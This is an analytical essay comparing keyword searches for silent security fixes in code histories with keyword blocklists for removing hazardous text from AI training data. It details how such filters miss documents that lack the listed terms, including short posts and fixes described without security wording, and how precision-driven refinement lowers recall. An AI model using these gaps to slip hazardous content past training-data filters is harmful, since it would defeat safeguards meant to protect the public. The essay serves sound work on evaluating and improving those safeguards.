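# Silent security fixes and keyword filters: what missed software patches suggest about removing hazardous text from AI training data

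## What keyword searches do in code history and in training data

A keyword filter sorts a large collection of text by checking each item for terms on a list. Software security researchers use such filters to find repairs of security flaws in programs' code history. Some AI developers use them to find hazardous text, such as material that could help someone build a biological weapon, and remove it before training a language model. In both settings, the filter can miss a relevant item that contains none of the listed terms. Software researchers have studied this problem for years in what they call "silent" security fixes. No study appears to have tested directly whether their experience carries over to training data, so for now that is a prediction.

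### Commits, fixes and vulnerability databases

Programmers who share a body of code save their changes in steps called commits. According to *CommitShield* (2025), a commit typically has a message, in which the author explains the change in ordinary language, and a diff, which records the lines of code that changed. Large projects hold hundreds of thousands of commits. Most add features, tidy the code or repair ordinary bugs. A small share are vulnerability-fixing commits, which repair a security flaw, whether or not the message mentions it.

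The main public catalogues of flaws are separate from the code. The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each disclosed flaw an identifier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then lists the flaw in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and adds details such as severity ratings and links to patches (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits*). Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports one count of 97,664 new CVEs for 2026 by mid-November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In April, NIST stopped trying to add details to every record, and it now does so routinely only for flaws that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026).

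Researchers mine old fixes for labelled examples that can train programs to detect flaws. The usual method, according to Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) in *Beyond the Diff*, is to link a CVE to the commit that fixed it, then label each changed function as vulnerable before the commit and safe after it. Finding the commit is hard. Of the 404,454 NVD records that Ouchebara and Dupont downloaded, only 30,773 (about 8%) had a patch link to a commit in the places they searched. Nguyen and colleagues used an earlier, smaller version of the NVD and added six other databases and a search of GitHub, but still could not match 88.7% of the records to a fix.

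Many researchers search commit messages for words like "overflow" or "vulnerability", largely to save labour. *SPI* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2021) began with 344,519 commits from four projects. Security fixes were a tiny portion of these, and labelling everything would have taken too much work. A keyword filter and manual checks reduced the set to 40,523 commits, which still took four professional security researchers 600 hours to label.

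### Hazardous text in a pretraining corpus

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that developers gather mostly from the internet. The corpus includes harmful material and is too large for people to read through. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the common ways of removing the harmful material: blocking certain web addresses, matching text against a word list, or running a classifier, which is a smaller model trained to recognise unwanted text.

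*Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, a research group that trains and releases open models, argues that training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a fragile alternative to removing hazardous text from its training data. Users find prompts that get round the refusals, and anyone who can download the model's weights can train them away. A model that never learned how to make a bomb is of little help to a bomb-maker even if it refuses nothing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reaches a similar view with more hesitation. It says filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but is still the safer option while safeguards added after training are weak. Filtering has a limit, though, since EleutherAI's filtered models did far better on hazardous topics when the relevant text was in the prompt.

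Developers filter training data in different ways and publish few details. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of personal data and sexual content before training, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. Developers who use word lists do so in large part because looking up strings takes almost no computing compared with running a model over every document. EleutherAI's pipeline, for instance, uses a blocklist to choose which documents a classifier should review.

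*Position* (2026), which warns that censors could use the same tools, notes that keyword matching can more easily remove specific facts or historical events, while trained classifiers can remove more abstract concepts. A dangerous procedure described without its usual name fits neither group well, because it is specific but may not contain the listed keywords.

### Two meanings of "silent fix"

In an invented example, a programmer adds a length check to an image library to stop attackers from corrupting memory with an oversized file, and writes the commit message "Tidy header parsing, closes #812". Two months later the flaw receives a CVE number and an NVD entry. This is an *unworded fix*, meaning a fix whose message contains no security wording.

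Now suppose the maintainer of a small web framework writes "Fix SQL injection in login form", naming a well-known type of database attack, and nobody requests a CVE number. This is an *unreported fix*, meaning that no public vulnerability database has an entry for it. A keyword search finds the login-form fix and misses the image-library fix. A search that starts from the NVD does the reverse.

Some commits affect security but have no mention of it in the subject line and no CVE number. *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009) describes a Linux kernel change whose subject line mentioned only a fix to "accounting". The change had serious security consequences, but it still had no CVE number more than ten months after it was published.

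Programmers often leave security words out of commit messages on purpose, because guidelines on coordinated disclosure advise them not to alert attackers before users have updated. Others just write short messages. *Code Change Intention, Development Artifact and History Vulnerability* (2025) gives a real fix whose entire message was "fixed #2475"; only the linked issue report showed that it concerned a vulnerability. Missing database entries have more to do with maintainers' judgement and effort. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) examined 250 reports that led to no CVE. Most did not include a reason, but in about a fifth someone pointed out that a fix already existed, and in about a tenth someone said the flaw posed little threat.

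The two kinds of silence can also change independently. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) relays kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman's argument that only a small fraction of the kernel's security fixes received CVEs, of which there were 1,005 between 2006 and 2018. In February 2024 the kernel project gained the power to assign CVE numbers itself, and Ouchebara and Dupont note that it has since assigned thousands a year. Far fewer kernel fixes should now go unreported, but the change doesn't make the commit messages any more explicit.

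Papers often mix the two meanings of "silent". Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FIXSEEKER*, define silent fixing by the absence of security wording, but their example is a kernel flaw that developers fixed in March 2017 and disclosed in September, which is a delay in reporting. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation*, count flaws as "silently fixed" when the databases record them late or never, but to illustrate the cause they cite the Apache software project's advice about what to leave out of commits. Zhou and colleagues use separate names, "silently patched" for flaws without a CVE and "implicit security patches" for fixes with unclear messages. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, call a fix silent if it carries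 no vulnerability-related information, including links to public discussion. They classify 361 of 832 cases (43%) as silent, but all 832 have CVEs, so the 43% is not the share of fixes that went unreported.

What counts as "unworded" depends on the keyword list. *PatchSeeker* (2025) discusses silent fixes and gives "[SECURITY-3037]" as an example of an uninformative message. The message doesn't describe the flaw, but any list that includes "security" would catch it.

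### Precision, recall and the unflagged pile

Suppose a keyword search runs over 10,000 commits, and suppose (unrealistically) that someone knows the truth about every one of them.

| | Fixes a vulnerability | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 9,540 | 9,700 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all items that belong to the target class: 400 / 10,000, or 4%.
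- Precision is the share of flagged items that truly belong to it: 240 / 300, or 80%.
- Recall is the share of the target class that the search flags: 240 / 400, or 60%.
- The elusion rate is the share of unflagged items that belong to the target class after all: 160 / 9,700, or about 1.6%.

Precision uses only the top row. A researcher who reads the 300 flagged commits can compute it exactly without looking at the other 9,700. Recall also depends on the 160 fixes in the bottom row. Recall would be 96% if that cell held 10 fixes and 19% if it held 1,000, while precision would stay at 80% in both cases. Estimating recall requires sampling the unflagged items or finding target items without using the keyword list.

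A low elusion rate can also mislead. In the table, 98.4% of the unflagged commits are correctly unflagged, yet the search missed two in every five fixes. The problem is worse in larger collections. EleutherAI's pipeline covered more than 400 million documents, and its blocklist let through around 90% of them. A hypothetical elusion rate of 0.1% would leave about 360,000 target documents among those let through.

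Precision also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of commits that are fixes, so a precision figure means little without it. The search in the table catches 60% of fixes and wrongly flags 60 in every 9,600 other commits. At those rates, its precision would be about 99% on a test set of 400 fixes and 400 other commits, but about 28% on 10,000 commits that include only 40 fixes. Cheng and colleagues test their detector both on a balanced set and on one with 25 other commits for every fix, and they regard the unbalanced set as closer to real life.

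### What a miss costs

A miner who finds 240 of 400 fixes has 240 usable examples and can search another project for more. Missing the other 160 makes the dataset smaller and may skew it. It does further harm if the miner uses unflagged commits as examples of harmless changes, because those 160 fixes are then mislabeled. But false alarms are usually the main problem for a miner, because someone has to read and discard each one. It is therefore sensible for miners to set a precision threshold, which is the minimum precision that a term or a whole list must reach to stay in use.

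A training-data filter is meant to keep certain text away from the model. The model still trains on the 160 misses, and the 240 successes do not make up for that. The failure may not be total, since a model might learn little from a few scattered documents. But how much leakage is tolerable has to be measured, and it can't be inferred from the filter's precision.

False alarms remove useful text from the training data, such as ordinary biology papers that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. This loss may be small. EleutherAI found that its blocklist removed about 10% of the training data with little harm on most benchmarks, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. That result covers one hazard, one family of fairly small models and a handful of general tests, so it is not safe to assume the same for other hazards, such as cybersecurity text.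 The loss also shrinks when the word list only selects documents for a classifier to check, because the classifier can still clear a false alarm, and only some computing is wasted. Documents that the word list misses never reach the classifier, so it can't correct those errors.

### The prediction, as three claims

If keyword filters on training data fail in the same way as keyword searches of code history, three things should be true. The failure rates may differ, because a commit message can be two words long, while a scientific paper has thousands of words in which a listed term could appear.

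1. Some target documents contain none of the listed terms. For software this is established: *Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020) found fixes listed in the NVD whose messages matched no term in its security pattern. For hazardous text it needs separate evidence.

2. Refining a list for precision does not reveal those documents, and can add to them. Suppose one term in the example accounts for 90 of the 300 flagged commits, 40 of them real fixes and 50 false alarms, and no other term catches any of these. Dropping it raises precision from 80% to 95%. It also lowers recall from 60% to 50%, and the 40 lost fixes join the 160 that were already in the pile nobody reads.

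3. Evaluations built with the same terms cannot see the missing documents. Suppose a researcher labels the 300 flagged commits by hand, keeps the 240 real fixes as a test set, and runs the original list on it. The list finds all 240. Measured recall is 100%, while true recall is still 60%.

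## How often real security fixes carry no security wording

Two studies searched the messages of known security fixes for a list of security terms. The share of fixes that matched no term ranged from about 10% to almost 99%, depending on the project and the list. The reasons the terms are missing also matter, because a longer list can catch some of these fixes but not others.

### Why programmers leave security out of the message

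Under disclosure guidelines, developers should stay silent about security fixes because anyone can read an open-source fix as soon as it is public, while most users get it only with the next release. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, linked 4,080 fixes to 3,094 flaws in the National Vulnerability Database. Developers had committed a fix for nearly 70% of the flaws before the flaws became public, and for more than half, they had done so over a week before.

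Some projects therefore have rules against revealing that a commit fixes a security flaw. The Apache Software Foundation, in *ASF Project Security for Committers*, tells developers to agree on a fix in private, commit it without any reference to security, publish a release, and only then announce the flaw. Afterwards, projects that use Subversion, an older system for recording commits, add the CVE number to the original message. The foundation tells projects that use Git, the most popular such system, not to do this, because editing a published commit causes technical problems. The commit message for an Apache fix in Git may therefore never mention security, even after the flaw has a CVE number and a public announcement.

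The message may also mislead readers. On a wiki page for its maintainers, the Apache Software Foundation recommends hiding the security change in a general cleanup. Even when a change is obviously about security, developers can describe it as extra hardening without revealing that attackers could exploit the flaw.

Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* gives Firefox developers similar instructions. It warns them against "trigger words" such as "security", "exploitable", "overflow" and "use-after-free" (a bug in which a program uses memory it has already released). Developers should leave out the usual full commit message and put the explanation in the private bug report, which becomes public later. If they have to run the patch on Mozilla's publicly visible test servers, they can mix it with other work or pretend that it does something else, such as improving performance. Mozilla's *Security Bug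 Life Cycle* reports both documented and suspected cases of outsiders watching Firefox commits for security patches.

Mozilla's trigger words are also the words a researcher would search for. The keyword list that Zhou and colleagues used for *SPI* includes "overflow", "use after free", "exploit" and several phrases with "security". When developers follow Mozilla's instructions, adding more flaw names to the list won't find their fixes. Ordinary words like "check" or "cleanup" might, but they would also match a great many commits unrelated to security.

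AI has weakened the case for this secrecy. According to Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process*, obscuring patches used to hinder attackers, but AI tools can now analyse most fixes, find the underlying flaw and often build a working demonstration of an attack. Mozilla now relies mainly on shipping fixes quickly, and it has cut back the approvals developers need before committing them. It still tells developers not to mention security in commit messages, so the change has not yet made Firefox's commit history easier to search for security fixes.

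Other projects have had the opposite rule. The contributor guide for DPDK, a set of libraries for fast network processing, required the CVE number in the patch. In *doc: relax requirement on commit messages of security fixes*, Boccassi (2022) proposed dropping the requirement when the agreed disclosure date allowed it. A search for "CVE" could therefore work well in one project and badly in another just because their policies differ.

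Security fixes can lack security wording for reasons other than secrecy. *Learning to Catch Security Patches* points out that some developers don't know they are fixing a vulnerability. They see a crash or a wrong result, repair it, and describe what they saw. Security fixes are easy to mistake for routine work because they are usually small. In Li and Paxson's data, the median security fix changed 7 lines of code, compared with 16 for other bug fixes. Li and Paxson also trained a program to tell the two kinds of fix apart by their messages, but it was nowhere near accurate enough for such a rare class. Only about 6% of the bug fixes in a random sample they labelled by hand concerned security.

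Sometimes only the code change shows that a commit concerns security. Cheng and colleagues describe a flaw in a Linux wireless driver, where a function accepted a station number without checking that it was within the permitted range. The fix compares the number with the maximum, lets the function report an error, and makes the calling code handle that error. A programmer could accurately describe this as "check station number and return an error". A reader would see the security problem only if they knew what happens when the number is too large, which is why some researchers build detectors that analyze the code change instead of the message.

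Finally, many programmers explain too little. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which about 44% of commit messages left out either what had changed or why. Long messages can also lack security wording. The messages that Zhou and colleagues collected from four C projects averaged 69 words, but some of those describing security fixes gave no clear sign of the fix's purpose.

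None of these studies measures how many of the fixes without security wording are due to each cause. This matters because a better keyword list can help find a fix that a programmer described as a "crash" instead of a "vulnerability", but it is little help when the programmer deliberately wrote "cleanup".

### Why two word lists gave such different results

*Learning to Catch Security Patches* gathered 2,879 fixes for flaws listed in the NVD as of July 2018 from the Linux kernel, the network analyser Wireshark and the encryption library OpenSSL. It then checked the fixes' commit messages against a pattern of security terms.

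| Project | Security fixes | Fixes that matched no term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireshark | 986 | 150 | 15.21% |
| Linux | 1,398 | 520 | 37.19% |
| OpenSSL | 495 | 489 | 98.78% |

Across all three projects, 1,159 of the 2,879 fixes (40%) matched nothing. Without OpenSSL, the share falls to 28%. The published paper gives its results only as percentages, and its text and table swap the totals for Linux and Wireshark. The figures here use the totals in the text, because only those produce the published percentages from whole numbers of fixes.

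The pattern was a poor fit for the task. Two earlier researchers had written it to find security problems in bug reports, not in commit messages. It includes many terms from web security, such as "clickjack" and "session fixation", but the three projects are written mainly in C, where memory errors are a common source of flaws. The pattern includes "overflow" but has no entry for "out of bounds", "use after free", "null pointer", "leak" or "crash".

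The parts of the pattern meant to find "vuln" and "CVE" also look malformed in print. If the researchers ran them in that form, they could have counted some explicit messages as silent. For example, the paper reproduces a fix whose message describes, in purely technical language, a gap between checking a directory and opening it that an attacker could exploit. The only listed term in the message is a CVE number, so a malformed CVE pattern could miss it. The error may be only in the printed version, but someone should recount the OpenSSL messages before relying on a figure as extreme as 98.78%.

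Zhou and colleagues found a much lower miss rate for Linux. They tested their keyword list on 238 commits from 2016 and 2017 that fixed flaws with CVE numbers. The list matched 89.49% of them and missed 25, or about 10.5%, compared with 37.19% in the other study.

The newer list is broader, which probably explains much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues included most of the older pattern's terms and added names of memory errors and very general words such as "fail", "valid", "limit", "prevent" and "initialize". In one of their examples, a Linux developer wrote that a commit fixes a possible "NULL pointer dereferencing", meaning that the program might try to use an empty memory address. The message matches "null pointer dereference" on the newer list but nothing in the older pattern.

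Because the filter includes general words, a message that says only that a function may "fail" counts as covered, although it contains no security wording in any normal sense. The 89.49% is therefore the share of known fixes that the filter would keep, and the share whose messages mention security could be quite a bit lower. General words also produce more false matches, and about half of the commits in the final labelled dataset were not security fixes.

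The test was also easy. Zhou and colleagues chose their keywords by reading CVE fixes and picking out common words, then tested the list on fixes for Linux CVEs. Their whole dataset contains exactly 238 of those, so they probably tested the list on some of the messages they had drawn it from. They also added Linux-specific terms, such as "oops", which kernel developers use for a certain kind of error report. Their dataset had another 807 CVE fixes from three other projects, but they give no coverage figure for those. The list might do considerably worse on a project whose fixes they had not read.

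The two Linux samples also cover different periods, and neither study ran the other's keyword list. This makes it impossible to say how much of the gap between 10.5% and 37% comes from the keywords and how much from the commits. Running both lists over the same commit messages would answer this with little effort.

### Fifty thousand messages on a six-level scale

A larger body of evidence comes from research that graded messages by how much they reveal. In *Are security commit messages informative? Not enough!*, Reis, Abreu and Pasareanu (2023) analysed 11,036 security commit messages from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and judged 56.6% of them poorly documented. Islam and Zacchiroli (2026) repeated the study in *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* without using the original data or code, and found no statistically significant difference in the results for the same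 site and period.

Islam and Zacchiroli also extended the study to other sites and later years. They collected records that linked to a fix from the NVD and from OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. This gave them 84,435 distinct commits, whose messages they looked up in Software Heritage, a large public archive of source code. After removing duplicates, bot-written messages and non-English messages, they had 50,673 left, dating from June 1999 to October 2025.

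Software then searched each message for dictionary entries in six categories:

- identifiers of a particular flaw, such as a CVE number
- codes for a type of weakness, such as CWE-79
- severity words, such as "high" or "critical"
- security words, such as "command injection", "sanitize" or "bypass"
- action words, such as "fix", "add" or "update"
- flaw words, such as "bug" or "issue"

The combination of categories determines the message's level. The table gives the rule for each level and the share of messages that reached it on GitHub and on all other hosting sites. It also gives the results for two software ecosystems: the Linux kernel and Maven, which distributes Java packages.

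| Level | Minimum content | GitHub | Other sites | Linux | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | All six categories | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Very good | Identifier, security word, action word and flaw word | 2.11% | 0.76% | 0.82% | 0.60% |
| Good | Security word, action word and flaw word | 8.22% | 35.77% | 38.91% | 3.32% |
| Medium | Action word, plus a flaw word or a security word | 31.03% | 41.70% | 41.31% | 19.44% |
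| Poor | Any one category | 43.07% | 19.91% | 18.17% | 54.90% |
| Very poor | Nothing recognised | 15.56% | 1.86% | 0.79% | 21.74% |
| Messages | | 24,764 | 25,909 | 3,297 | 2,829 |

On GitHub, 10.33% of messages were "good" or better, compared with 36.53% on other sites, and 15.56% contained no entry from the dictionary, compared with 1.86%. The type of software may explain this difference more than the site does. Ubuntu, a Linux-based operating system, accounts for 21,158 messages in the breakdown by ecosystem, and operating-system projects generally scored well.

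These levels give only a range for how many messages lack a security word. A "very poor" message can't contain one, a message that is "good" or better must, and a message at either of the two levels in between may or may not. "Fix bug" and "Fix command injection" are both "medium", although a keyword search would find only the second. The share of messages without a security word could therefore be anywhere from 15.56% to 89.67% on GitHub, and from 1.86% to 63.47% on other sites.

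Even an exact figure would differ from a keyword list's miss rate, because the scale puts CVE numbers and other identifiers in a separate category from security words. A message that gives only a CVE number has no security word, but any list that includes "CVE" will catch it.

Islam and Zacchiroli do not report how many messages have no security word, or how many of those also lack an identifier. They say their public replication package contains the messages and all the scripts, so someone should be able to get both counts by rerunning the dictionary search. This would probably be the most useful next step for finding out how often a security word list would fail on reported fixes, since it would cover many more projects than the older word-list tests did.

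A miss rate from one project may not apply to another, as Linux and Maven show. In Linux, 39.73% of messages were "good" or better and fewer than 1% had nothing recognisable, compared with 3.92% and 21.74% in Maven. Maven probably has a larger share of messages without a security word, but the scale alone doesn't prove it because the possible shares overlap, at 0.79% to 60.27% for Linux and 21.74% to 96.08% for Maven. Islam and Zacchiroli suggest that long-established projects with formal rules for contributions may encourage clearer messages. Apache's instructions could be another factor, since Apache maintains many Java projects, but nobody has tested this.

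Messages on GitHub also seem to be getting worse. Subtracting the results up to August 2022 from those up to October 2025 leaves 9,940 newer messages. About 7.9% of these were "good" or better, compared with 11.9% of the older ones. The share with no recognised entry rose from 14.1% to 17.8%. A keyword list that worked on old commits may therefore miss more of the recent ones.

Stricter formatting doesn't seem to solve the problem, since a message can follow a format without mentioning security. Some projects follow the Conventional Commits Specification, in which each message begins with a label such as "fix". Only 8.5% of the messages in this format were "good" or better, compared with 24.3% of the rest. But fewer of them were "very poor" (4.70% against 8.70%), perhaps because the label often counts as an action word. The comparison doesn't adjust for the type of project, so we can't conclude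 that the format makes messages less informative.

### Unreported fixes and messages by coding agents

All of these samples start from vulnerability databases, so they cover reported flaws and provide little evidence about fixes for unreported ones. The share of messages without security wording could be higher among unreported fixes, because a developer who doesn't recognise a flaw will neither name it nor request a CVE number. It could also be lower, because a flaw that never goes through formal disclosure may not be subject to any secrecy rule. Irsan, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Identification on Data in the Wild* that the two groups differ in their messages and types of flaw, so it would be a mistake to apply the percentages for reported fixes to unreported ones.

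Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and submit code changes, might write fuller messages than people do, which would make security fixes easier to find. Rabbi and colleagues offer some evidence on this from 33,596 pull requests (proposed sets of commits that a project can accept or reject) by five agents, including GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI Codex.

Rabbi and colleagues searched the pull requests for 66 security terms, and for general words like "fix" when they appeared near a security term. This left 1,047. They then used a language model to classify each one by its title and description, and it labeled 675 as security-related. Those contained 2,823 commit messages, of which 70.4% explained both what had changed and why. The share ranged by agent from 31.3% for Codex to 79.5% for Devin.

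These results can't show how often agents write security fixes without security wording, because the study included only pull requests that contained a security term. The measure of quality doesn't help either, because a message can explain what changed and why without any security wording, as in "Copy at most 64 bytes, because longer names break the header."

The data also come from a version of the collection last updated in August 2025, and agents have changed a lot since then. A better test would first identify agents' commits that fix vulnerabilities, using the code or later reports, and then examine the wording of the commit messages.

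## Building a keyword list and refining it to a precision threshold

People who need a keyword list often start with someone else's. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) started with 52 security terms from an earlier study and added 53 more using a NIST glossary. Rabbi and colleagues later combined three published lists, including one by Paul and colleagues. Borrowing saves work, but a word missing from the original list can also be missing from every list built from it.

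Paul and colleagues searched code review comments from Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops. Their keyword list flagged 7,572 comments. Two of the researchers checked them all and discarded 6,235 (82%) that clearly had nothing to do with security. Many false alarms come from words with two meanings. "Overflow" can mean a memory error, but it is also a web design setting for content that doesn't fit in its box. The researchers kept such words on the list, which left them more comments to read. Nobody can read every flagged item in a much larger collection, so whoever builds the list has to make it more precise.

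### Three rounds of refinement in JavaVFC

Bui, Tun and colleagues (2024), in *JAVAVFC*, wanted a large set of vulnerability-fixing commits in Java. They selected 34,321 projects on GitHub that had more than 50 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), left out tutorials and course material, and collected three years of commits, up to February 2024. They then built their list as follows:

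1. They searched the commit messages for security keywords that two other researchers had published in 2017.
2. They drew a random sample of the flagged commits. Three annotators, each with at least five years' programming experience, independently judged whether each commit fixed a vulnerability.
3. The annotators discussed their disagreements and adjusted the keywords.
4. They repeated the process until precision passed 0.7, then ran the final list over all the projects.

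The table shows the three rounds, with the numbers of confirmed fixes calculated from the published percentages. Kappa measures how much the annotators agreed beyond chance, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

| Round | Commits labelled | Confirmed fixes | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 164 | 41.00% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 433 | 39.36% | 0.47 |
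| 3 | 400 | 286 | 71.50% | 0.74 |

Precision did not improve with the changes made after round 1, but it rose by 32 percentage points with those made after round 2. Bui and colleagues don't say which keywords they changed at each stage, but they give examples from the final list. Some are narrow phrases, such as "bypass keyguard" (the keyguard is Android's lock screen) and "malicious app can modify". The list also has exclusions that cancel matches that are probably irrelevant, including mentions of MS-DOS, links to the programming site Stack Overflow, and messages about fixing tests. The word "vulnerability" counts as a match unless ".xml" follows it, as in a file name.

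This procedure is much better at finding bad terms than at finding missing ones. The annotators read only flagged commits, so they could find a new phrase only in a message that already matched a listed term. They would never see a fix with the message "Tidy header parsing". Bui and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss fixes that don't use the selected keywords, but they did not measure recall in any round.

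Exclusions can also remove real fixes, and one in this list may be a mistake. "ReDoS" is among the patterns to find, while "redos" is among the exclusions. ReDoS is an attack that uses text designed to make a program's pattern-matching code run for an extremely long time. The exclusion may be there for messages about "undos and redos" in an editor, which the short pattern "dos" could otherwise match. But if the search ignores case and an exclusion rejects the whole message, the list discards every fix that mentions ReDoS. If the search is case-sensitive, it discards only the fixes that write the name in lower case. The full patterns are public in a file called regex.txt, and anyone planning to reuse them can check for this problem by first testing them on a message like "Fix ReDoS in email validation".

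### How reliable the 71.5% figure is

The annotators confirmed 286 of the 400 commits in the final sample. This gives a 95% confidence interval for precision of about 67% to 76%, so the true precision may be below the 70% threshold. The stopping rule also favours samples that overstate precision. A list with a true precision of 68% would pass the test nearly one time in five, and a builder who keeps revising and retesting gets several chances. The annotators would have had to confirm 298 commits for the lower end of the interval to exceed 70%.

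Some of the improvement in precision may also have come from the annotators. The rise in kappa from 0.47 to 0.74 suggests that they had reached a clearer shared definition of a fix. If that definition was also broader, precision would have risen even with the same keyword list. Relabelling some round 2 commits by the round 3 standard would help separate the two explanations, but Bui and colleagues don't report doing this.

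The samples may also contain duplicate commits. The results of the three rounds work out to about 883 confirmed fixes, but the published set of hand-checked fixes contains only 784 "unique" ones. The other 99 may be duplicates, since GitHub hosts many modified versions of Android that share much of their history. Six copies of one Android component account for 18.2% of the commits in the two published datasets. If the round 3 sample included several copies of the same commit, it held less information than 400 distinct commits would, and the real interval is wider than 67% to 76%. The keyword list may also do worse on Java projects unrelated to Android.

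The final list flagged 16,837 commits, which Bui and colleagues released as a larger dataset without checking each one. At 71.5% precision, about 12,000 of these fix a vulnerability and about 4,800 do not. That error rate may be acceptable for training a detector that can tolerate some wrong labels.

### Extracting 6,178 terms from biology papers

A blocklist can also be developed without reading samples of flagged text. EleutherAI had papers that experts had already sorted into two groups, so it could generate terms automatically and count how often each one appeared in either group. The papers came from WMDP, a benchmark that tests models on proxy knowledge, which is relatively harmless technical knowledge that stands in for hazardous knowledge. EleutherAI compared 15,231 papers containing biological proxy knowledge (the target papers) with 59,041 general biology papers.

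EleutherAI instructed Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to extract specialised scientific terms from each target paper and to skip ordinary English, terms common to many sciences, and words that COVID-19 had made familiar, such as "pandemic" and "coronavirus". The model then judged each term in isolation for relevance to biological risk. Each term also needed a minimum pos-ratio, a score that compares its use in target papers with its use in general biology papers. EleutherAI tried several minimums on a separate set of documents and chose 0.4. The resulting list had 6,178 terms.

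A language model is evidently quite permissive when it judges terms in isolation. EleutherAI printed a random sample of 100 terms, and many are the names of viruses or laboratory techniques, but the sample also includes "bioinformatics", "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells) and the brand name of a kit for extracting DNA. It even includes "coronaviruses", although the instructions ruled out "coronavirus".

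The paper describes the pos-ratio in two incompatible ways. It defines the score as the percentage of target papers that contain a term, divided by the number of general biology papers that contain it. But it also says that a minimum of 0.4 means target papers make up at least 40% of the term's occurrences, which would make the score a share. A term that appears in 30 target papers and 70 general ones has a share of 30/100, or 0.30, and would fail. If the score is instead the quotient of the two counts, it is 30/70, or 0.43, and the term would pass. Read literally, the definition would require about 61 target papers for every general one, and "bioinformatics" could hardly have survived. The share is the most plausible reading, and the calculations below use it. Anyone reproducing the list would need to check the published code.

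The choice of comparison papers probably inflates the scores. WMDP used keywords to exclude papers on the hazardous topics from its general biology set, so a term connected with those topics will be rarer in that set than in biology as a whole, which raises its score.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many listed terms a document must contain to be flagged. It says in several places that the minimum is two, but elsewhere that no action is taken unless a document contains "more than two", which would mean at least three. A diagram's caption suggests that one is enough. EleutherAI's blog post says "two or more", so that is probably the real rule. None of these descriptions makes clear whether a repeated term counts twice.

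Requiring two terms compensates for some of the weak terms on the list, since a page that mentions only "bioinformatics" will not be removed. But it also makes the filter miss more hazardous text, mostly in short documents. If a hazardous text uses a listed term once every 200 words on average, at random positions, a 1,000-word extract would contain at least two about 96% of the time, but a 100-word forum post would do so only about 9% of the time.

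### Setting the threshold on the whole list or on each term

Bui and colleagues applied their threshold to the whole list, while EleutherAI applied one to each term. The same threshold can produce very different lists, depending on which method the builder uses.

Suppose a code history contains 1,000 vulnerability-fixing commits, and a keyword list has three terms that never flag the same commit. Term A flags 300 commits, of which 270 are fixes. Term B flags 500, of which 300 are fixes. Term C flags 2,000, of which 200 are fixes.

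| Terms kept | Commits flagged | Fixes found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2,800 | 770 | 27.5% | 77% |
| A and B | 800 | 570 | 71.25% | 57% |
| A only | 300 | 270 | 90% | 27% |

A builder who sets a precision threshold of 0.7 for the whole list would drop only C, which raises precision from 27.5% to 71.25% and lowers recall from 77% to 57%. A threshold of 0.7 for each term would also remove B, whose own precision is 60%, and recall would fall to 27%. A threshold of 0.4 for each term would keep A and B, the same result as 0.7 for the whole list.

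In a real project, the builder would not have the recall column, so dropping C would look like a clear success.

*Automated Mapping of Vulnerability Advisories onto their Fix Commits*, a 2021 paper on matching published flaws to their fixes, describes this as a trade-off: the fewer commits a filter keeps, the more likely it is to discard the right one. But dropping a term loses only the fixes that no other term finds, so some terms can be dropped without losing any. Dropping C would lose 200 fixes, while keeping it would bring in nine false alarms for each of them. A researcher collecting examples would probably drop C, but someone removing hazardous documents might well keep it, particularly if a classifier can check what it flags.

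Another option may be to narrow a term instead of dropping it. Suppose C is "crash", and requiring a second word such as "attacker" or "malformed" nearby reduces its matches to 180 commits, 120 of them fixes. The full list would then have a precision of 70.4% and a recall of 69%. It would meet the same threshold as A and B alone and find 120 more fixes.

Rabbi and colleagues had such a rule for general words like "fix", which counted only near a security term. But any security term was enough to flag a pull request by itself, so the rule, as described, could not have flagged any more pull requests or removed any false alarms. The rule would have been more useful for ambiguous security terms. "Injection" was their most frequent match, but programmers also use it for a routine way of connecting parts of a program. "Payload", another common match, often just means the data in a message.

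Setting a precision threshold for each term does not guarantee that the whole list will meet it. Suppose two terms each flag 100 documents, 50 of them correctly, so each has a precision of 50%. If they flag the same 50 target documents but different false alarms, the combined list flags 150 documents, only 50 of which are targets, and its precision is 33%. Builders who filter term by term therefore still need to measure the precision of the combined list.

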